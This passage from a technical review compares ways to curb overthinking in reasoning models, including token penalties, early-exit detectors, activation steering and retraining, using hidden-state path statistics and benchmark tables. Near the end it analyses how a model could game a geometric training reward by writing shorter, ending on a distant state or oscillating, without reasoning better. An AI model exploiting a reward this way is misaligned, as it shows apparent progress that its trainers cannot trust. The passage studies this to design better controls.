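The penalty's effect on the path depends on what the model writes instead of the penalized word. The effects below are inferred from the text and assume that each approach has its own region of hidden-state space.

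| What the model does instead | Expected path |
|---|---|
| Continues a promising approach | Stays in the current region |
| Continues a dead end | Stays in the current region |
| Changes approach in other words | Jumps to a new region, as without the penalty |
| Changes approach once the penalty ends | Jumps later |

A path that stays in its region could therefore mean that the penalty kept the model on a good approach or on a bad one. The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 has both cases. All its thoughts are shorter than 600 tokens, so TIP would penalize every switch equally. Preventing the first switch would probably lead the model straight to 47, but preventing the switch after thought 3 would leave it with a division that cannot give a count.

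There is some evidence of trapping. Fan and colleagues took 50 MATH500 problems that a model had got wrong, gave the model part or all of its wrong trace, and had it answer again. They report markedly lower accuracy under TIP, which they attribute to less rechecking.

SmartSwitch has a different effect because it deletes text. The model returns to exactly the hidden state it had before the switch, and the path branches from there. The next states come from the inserted prompt, so a measurement of the model's own movement should exclude them.

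The published results for these methods are accuracies, lengths, word counts and probabilities, not hidden-state paths. Fan and colleagues map reasoning with and without CyclicReflex. The trace without it looks more scattered, and its sharp turns begin with reflection words. But the maps place each step by how likely it makes the final answer, not by its hidden state, and they show individual examples.

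### A paired test from a shared prefix

Comparing whole traces would be misleading, especially for NoWait. A random walk that is 30% shorter is about 20% more direct, so shortening the text could make the path look better organized even if the reasoning stayed the same.

Researchers could avoid this by starting both versions from the same text. They would take traces written without a penalty, cut each one just before a switch word, and have the model continue 16 times with the penalty and 16 times without it. They would then keep the first 300 tokens of every continuation. The displacement is the gap $g$ from the previous section, measured here from the last 50 tokens of the shared text to tokens 251 to 300 of the continuation. The effect of the penalty is

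$$d = \bar g_{\text{penalty}}-\bar g_{\text{no penalty}}$$

The bars denote averages over the 16 continuations. A negative $d$ means the penalty keeps the path closer to where it was. Skipping the first 250 tokens reduces the direct effect of the changed word. As a control, penalizing equally common words that don't introduce switches would show how much any change in wording moves the path.

Revisits need a separate count, such as the share of new states whose nearest earlier state belongs to an older thought. Ordinary cycle counts favor longer traces, which have more earlier states to return to. The shared text removes this advantage by giving both groups the same older states.

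Judges who see only the text would also mark whether each continuation changes approach. If the penalty reduces these changes but $d$ is close to zero, changing approach does not move the path far. If neither the changes nor the displacement falls, the model is probably using other words to switch. A drop in both would support the jump hypothesis, provided the control penalty has no similar effect.

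To connect the result to underthinking, researchers would use the continuation test from the previous section to separate premature switches from sound ones and analyze each group. The penalty should raise accuracy after premature switches and lower it after sound ones, even if it shortens the displacement equally in both.

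## Shortening traces by stopping, steering or retraining

A word penalty changes the hidden-state path only by changing the text. Early exit instead ends the trace before the model would, steering alters the hidden states while the model is writing, and retraining alters the weights that produce those states. Methods that save the same number of tokens can therefore change the path in very different ways.

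### What early exit does to the path

If an exit rule stops a trace at token 2,000, the first 2,000 states are unchanged and the model never generates the rest of the path. The only new states come from the cue that prompts the answer and from the answer itself.

Stopping a trace early can greatly improve its path statistics without changing any of the remaining states. In the worked example of a stall, cutting the last two moves raises displacement per step from 0.53 to 1 and lowers mean curvature from 3.37 to 0. Even cutting a random walk without regard to its states makes it look more direct. A better path score therefore doesn't show better reasoning. The useful test of an exit rule compares its accuracy with that of equally large cuts in arbitrary places.

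### Stopping on hidden states

Wang and colleagues built the ROM detector on their boundary experiment, in which a probe separated the states just before the first correct answer from those just after it. At each token, one component summarizes all the states so far from a late layer, and another combines this summary with a memory of earlier summaries. The detector then outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the model has passed its first correct answer. When the score exceeds 0.5, ROM deletes the text back to the nearest line break or sentence end and adds a cue for the final answer. ROM leaves the reasoning model unchanged, but each model needs its own detector, with about 20 million parameters.

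The first solution was correct in 273 of the 284 training responses, so the detector could learn to treat every second attempt as redundant. To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which a wrong solution comes before a correct one. They then tested the detector on 15 natural traces in which a model had corrected itself. It cut ten of these traces before the first correct solution was complete when trained without the added examples, and two when trained with them. On 130 traces without self-correction, both versions stopped too early about one time in ten.

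Across five models and five benchmarks, ROM shortened outputs by 28% to 77% and matched or improved accuracy in 22 of 25 combinations. On two of the models, the researchers also separated the effects of the cut and the cue. Adding the cue to complete traces changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.4 points. Cutting at a fixed position while keeping the same share of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 15.0 points, and random cuts lowered it by 7.2 to 19.6, so ROM clearly picks better stopping points than chance.

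To test how useful the checks are, Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the detector that counts the first check after a correct answer as productive. Qwen3-8B's outputs became 36.6% longer, but average accuracy rose by only 0.25 points, so that first check is nearly always redundant for this model.

The effect on hard problems is less certain, because the tests allowed only 8,192 tokens per response. Without early exit, Qwen3-8B used 6,258 tokens on average on AIME 2025, which means many traces must have hit the limit. These tests can't show how much ROM would hurt performance on problems that need 15,000 tokens of sound reasoning. In seven of eight combinations, ROM stopped less often on problems the model never solved than on the others, which is somewhat reassuring.

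### Stopping on a burst of uncertainty

An exit rule can also do without hidden states. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, use the model's next-token probabilities. The "path" in the title is a line of reasoning rather than a sequence of hidden states. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the entropy there is

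$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

The deviation index compares the average entropy of the last $W$ tokens with the average over the whole trace so far:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{(H_{i-W+1}+\dots+H_i)/W}{(H_1+\dots+H_i)/i}$$

If the whole trace averages 0.2 and the recent window averages 0.5, the index is 2.5. When the index is above a chosen threshold at the end of a unit of text, the system ends the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer.

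The method uses entropy as a soft count of words such as "wait" and "but". In 45.9 million tokens from three DeepSeek models, the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the largest contributions came mainly from transition words. The motivating example is a geometry problem in which a model found the right answer, made a mistake while checking it and then kept expressing doubt.

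This rule suits that example better than it suits most redundant checking. Entropy stays low when a model rechecks its work and confirms each line without trouble, so the index should not rise. When a model repeats itself verbatim, it predicts each next token with near certainty, so the index should fall just when stopping would help most. A burst of uncertainty can also occur when the model rightly abandons a dead end, and stopping it then would do harm.

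The ROM study tested this rule and TERMINATOR, which predicts from hidden states whether a model has reached its eventual answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

| Exit rule | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 4,274 | 27.0% | 6,258 |
| Path deviation | 65.9% | 4,300 | 27.0% | 6,149 |
| TERMINATOR | 64.4% | 3,640 | 26.3% | 7,203 |
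| ROM | 68.3% | 2,416 | 27.3% | 4,126 |

The path deviation rule saved almost nothing. Guan and colleagues report larger accuracy gains than earlier exit methods. The token limit may explain part of the conflict with these results, because it ends many traces before doubt can escalate late in the trace. TERMINATOR's longer outputs on AIME probably reflect random variation between runs or longer final answers, since a rule that only removes text can't lengthen a trace. The AIME accuracies have margins of error of 13 to 14 points, so they show neither harm nor benefit.

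### How much a perfect exit rule could save

The October 2026 study by Guan and colleagues, which introduced truncation probing, also estimates the best that any exit rule could do. It compares three decisions that an ideal chooser could make if given the measured accuracy at every possible stopping point: whether to reason in full or not at all on each question, what token limit to set for each question, and where to stop each trace. Reasoning in full averaged 72.3% accuracy over six models and four groups of benchmarks.

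| Decision | Token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Token budget needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, per question | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| Token limit, per question | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Stopping point, per trace | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The order of the rows follows from the definitions, so only the gaps between the rows are informative. A token limit can be zero or very large, so it includes the all-or-nothing choice, and separate stopping points can reproduce any shared limit.

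Noise exaggerates the last gap, between 76% and 81%. The accuracy at each stopping point on a trace is estimated from 16 answers, so its standard error is 12.5 points if the true rate is 50%. The accuracy for a limit shared by a question's 16 traces is estimated from 256 answers, so its standard error is only about 3 points. The upward bias noted earlier for the peak of a trace therefore inflates the 81% more than the 76%.

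Deciding trace by trace still makes sense because a limit that suits one trace will often be wrong for another. For the same model and question, the share of tokens after the accuracy peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces.

Guan and colleagues also tested one real method of each kind. ThinkSwitcher determines whether the model reasons at all, Predictive Scheduling sets token limits, and ThinkBrake stops a trace based on token probabilities. All three fell short of the best possible result for their kind. The comparison did not include ROM or path deviation monitoring, and its token counts leave out the computation needed for the exit signal. The comparison therefore indicates how much these methods could improve rather than which one to use.

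### Finding a direction for overthinking

Steering moves the current state directly. It also influences later states through the words that follow and through the values that the model saves at each token for attention to use later, so later states can differ even if the next word stays the same.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, looked for a single direction that represents overthinking. They had each model answer 20,000 mathematics questions five times, then kept 500 "redundant" questions and 500 "concise" ones. A question was redundant if all five responses ran past 16,000 tokens without ending and contained more than 20 words such as "wait". It was concise if all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and contained no such words.

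For the redundant questions, they recorded the hidden state at a hesitation word partway through a response. For the concise ones, they recorded the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction $r$ is the average of the first set minus the average of the second, scaled to length 1. Steering then removes part of every hidden state's component along $r$, at all layers and all tokens:

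$$h' = h - \alpha\,(r\cdot h)\,r$$

The two sets differ in more than overthinking. One has states taken at the word "wait" in the middle of a long text, from questions the model couldn't finish answering. The other has states taken before the first word, from easy questions. So the direction may represent the question's difficulty, the position in the text or the word "wait". Nobody checked whether the endless responses had reached a correct answer, so many may not contain overthinking as defined here.

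Removing the direction shortened the responses of DeepSeek's 7B model on MATH500. But when $\alpha$ exceeded 1.5, the token count rose again almost to its original level, and the output could break down. For example, when asked what power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by an endless string of zeros.

### From one direction to a subspace

Huang and colleagues attribute the breakdown to noise in $r$. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and found that ten directions accounted for over 70% of the variance in the hidden states. They call the space spanned by the leading directions a manifold, although it is flat. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, the new steering direction is

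$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{UU^\top r}{\|UU^\top r\|}$$

This keeps only the part of $r$ that lies in the subspace. With the new direction, the token count kept falling as $\alpha$ increased.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation. Their formula gives the expected squared noise as the variance outside the subspace divided by the number of samples, summed over the two sets. With about 100 samples per set and less than 30% of the variance outside the subspace, this is less than $2 \times 0.3/100 = 0.6\%$ of the total variance. That seems small compared with the gap between the two sets, which separate clearly in their plots.

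Repeatedly removing the component along $r$ could also cause the breakdown. Each layer adds its output to the state from the layer below, and steering multiplies the state's component along $r$ by $1-\alpha$ at every layer. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of what one layer adds along $r$ is left ten layers later. With $\alpha$ above 1, steering flips the component's sign at each layer.

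The new direction may also change the hidden states more at the same $\alpha$. Hidden states vary most along the leading directions, so their components there tend to be large, and removing a given fraction of a larger component moves the state further. A fair comparison would match the two directions by how far they move the states.

### Steering on easy and hard problems

The savings were largest on easy problems. The table gives results for four models DeepSeek distilled from R1, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

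| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 76.7 → 77.2% | −71% | 26.7 → 30.0% | −11% |
| Qwen-7B | 87.5 → 87.6% | −62% | 50.0 → 53.3% | −22% |
| Llama-8B | 82.7 → 82.8% | −55% | 33.3 → 50.0% | −16% |
| Qwen-14B | 93.2 → 93.6% | −41% | 66.7 → 63.3% | −19% |

Three of the four AIME changes are one problem out of 30, but Llama-8B gained five problems. Two rival methods also gained four problems on that model, so its unsteered score may have been unusually low.

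Steering the 7B model more strongly, at $\alpha = 0.5$, cut its tokens on MATH500 by 77% but also lowered its accuracy, which Huang and colleagues attribute to reasoning too quickly for complex problems. They therefore chose $\alpha = 0.3$. Because they chose this value on the same benchmark they report, the model's MATH500 result is slightly overstated.

*SEAL* (2025) uses a more specific contrast. It uses keywords to sort the parts of a trace into execution, reflection and transition, then subtracts the average layer-20 state for reflection and transition from the average for execution. It adds the resulting vector only at the blank lines between parts. Both averages come from the middle of traces, which removes much of the difference in position that affects Huang and colleagues' direction.

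In SEAL's own tests, the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.0% to 78.0%, with 30% fewer tokens. Penalizing reflection and transition words gave 76.6%, so most of the gain did not require steering. Huang and colleagues measured a similar 77.8% with SEAL, but their unsteered model scored 76.4%, a gain of only 1.4 points. SEAL's standard settings use greedy decoding, while Huang and colleagues' unsteered model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Because greedy decoding often traps small distilled models in loops, much of SEAL's original gain may come from breaking those loops.

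On harder problems, the results are mixed. SEAL raised accuracy on a hard part of MATH500 by 14.1 points for the 1.5B model and 4.2 for the 7B model, but lowered it by 1.1 for QwQ-32B-Preview. In Huang and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the 14B model solved two fewer problems with SEAL, and the 7B model one fewer.

### Steering toward a target

Both methods push states away from something undesirable without specifying how far the states should move. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that such steering can overshoot and cause underthinking. In *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) address overthinking and underthinking together, although they use "underthinking" to mean exploring too little rather than abandoning a promising approach.

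Steering can instead move the hidden state toward a target. Sun and colleagues, who found that the steps of a solution occupy separate regions of hidden-state space, derive ideal trajectories and use them to correct the reasoning or control its length. The target can then differ from one step to the next. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* learns a transformation from the states of verbose reasoning to those of concise reasoning, so the change it makes depends on the current state.

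*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* also finds that efficient steps form a concentrated region. If good, concise reasoning stays in a small region, a narrow spread of states doesn't by itself indicate stalling or overthinking.

The model may partly determine a trace's length before the trace begins. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes work in which a linear probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden states of the input. The survey interprets this as implicit control over length, but a probe that only recognized hard questions would also predict longer traces. To establish control, researchers would have to steer along the probe's direction before the first token and check whether the length changes on questions of equal difficulty.

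### The direct mark of steering on the path

Steering can change path statistics even when the text stays the same. The effect at the steered layer depends on the method.

| Intervention | Direct effect on the moves |
|---|---|
| Add one vector to every state | None, because the vector cancels between neighboring states |
| Remove a direction from every state | Moves shrink along that direction |
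| Add a vector only at blank lines, as SEAL does | A jump away at each blank line and a jump back after it |

For example, a move with a component of 3 along the removed direction and 4 perpendicular to it has length 5. Removing the direction completely shortens the move to 4. The arithmetic of the intervention fully explains this change, but someone who measured the path might conclude that the reasoning had become calmer.

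Researchers could separate steering's direct effect on the hidden states from a change in reasoning by running the steered text through the unsteered model and recording the states. Any remaining difference from the original path comes from the text. Huang and colleagues report token counts, accuracies and sample responses, which show that the text changed but not how the path did. In their examples, steering removes most hesitation and repeated checking, and steering in the opposite direction adds more.

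### Retraining and the comparison of states

Retraining creates a further difficulty because it changes how the model turns text into hidden states, so the same sentence can have different coordinates before and after. If training doubled every hidden state, displacement per step would double and Jiang and colleagues' curvature would halve, even for identical text. If training rotated the whole space, those statistics would stay the same, but an old steering direction or probe would no longer line up with the new hidden states.

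One result suggests that retraining can change the hidden states only slightly. Wang and colleagues applied the detector they had trained on Qwen3-8B to a version of that model retrained with L1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to control reasoning length. On 40 MATH500 problems, the detector removed another 21.6% of the tokens and left accuracy unchanged. The retrained model's states must have stayed similar enough for the detector to work, at least near the first correct answer.

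A comparison of paths should therefore separate changes in the text from changes in the weights. Running the old traces through both versions of the model shows how the new weights change the path when the text stays the same. To measure the effect of the new text, researchers can run the new traces through the old model and compare their paths with those of the old traces.

### Training on parts of a trace

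Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers gives every part of a trace the same credit. In the version of the invented trace that ends with 46, the fourth thought reaches the correct answer, 47, and the sixth moves away from it, but a reward for the final answer penalizes both thoughts equally.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) introduces DASH, which assigns credit by segment. It uses the model's intermediate answers as checkpoints, rewarding segments that lead to a correct checkpoint and penalizing segments that lead away from one. In a simplified version for the invented trace, the fourth thought would receive +1, the fifth, which only repeats the correct answer, 0, and the sixth −1. This directly discourages harmful overthinking. To discourage redundant checks of a correct answer, the rule would also need to penalize segments that leave the answer unchanged.

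DASH helped on hard problems. On AIME 2025, it achieved the highest accuracy of the methods compared and reduced repetition, abandoned approaches and extremely long traces. The study also found that, among traces of similar length, incorrect ones had more abandoned approaches and unresolved contradictions. This comparison controls for length, but it only links these features to wrong answers and doesn't show whether the abandoned approaches were promising.

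Rollout editing changes the training examples instead of the credit. A rollout is a trace that the model samples during training. *Dynamic Rollout Editing*, mentioned earlier for how it locates the first verifiable answer, uses this approach. If an edit cuts a rollout at that answer, the retained states are unchanged, as in early exit. But the training that follows changes the weights, and therefore the paths of future traces. A cut in the wrong place could then teach the model to omit useful checks on other problems too.

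### A reward for the shape of the path

Jiang and colleagues used the two measures from their TRACED detector as a training reward. They normalize displacement per token ($M$) and mean curvature ($K$), and add the difference to the ordinary reward for correctness and format:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\left(\text{Norm}(M) - \text{Norm}(K)\right)$$

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question (eight here) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The tests used two small conventional models.

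| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with TRACED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 30.93% | 39.65% | 43.97% |
| | MATH | 24.60% | 28.33% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 62.25% | 67.83% | 71.22% |
| | MATH | 44.00% | 47.20% | 50.10% |

The geometric reward improved on ordinary GRPO by 2.3 to 4.3 points. These gains are useful, but the experiment used small conventional models, which seldom write the long checks that make up overthinking, so it provides little evidence about that failure. The MATH averages could also hide losses on the hardest problems.

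A model could raise this reward without reasoning better, most easily by writing less. Jiang and colleagues' growth exponents imply that halving the length of a trace raises displacement per token by about 13% if the answer is correct and 39% if it is incorrect, so wrong answers gain more from being shorter. A model could also end on a token whose state is far from the first token's state, since net displacement depends only on those two states. Going back and forth between two states would also keep the curvature low under their formula.

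The reward can even be higher for scattered jumps, the shape expected of underthinking, than for a straight path. When both measures are standardized across the four worked paths, the scattered jumps score 2.2 and the straight path scores 1.1.

The small weight of 0.1 limits these incentives only when some responses are right and others wrong. Standard GRPO converts the rewards $R_i$ in a group into advantages:

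$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If all eight answers are wrong and equally well formatted, only the geometric terms differ. The factor 0.1 appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. On the hardest questions, the model would learn which wrong answers to imitate from geometry alone. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from such groups, so the geometric term might help just by providing a signal, but it could equally reinforce a shortcut.

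Accuracy rose in all four tests, so the model evidently did not take shortcuts at the expense of correct answers. Researchers could test whether geometry caused the gain by replacing the geometric term in the reward with a small bonus for shorter responses and training again. They could also compute $M$ and $K$ with a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could raise the reward only by changing the text, not how the model represents it.
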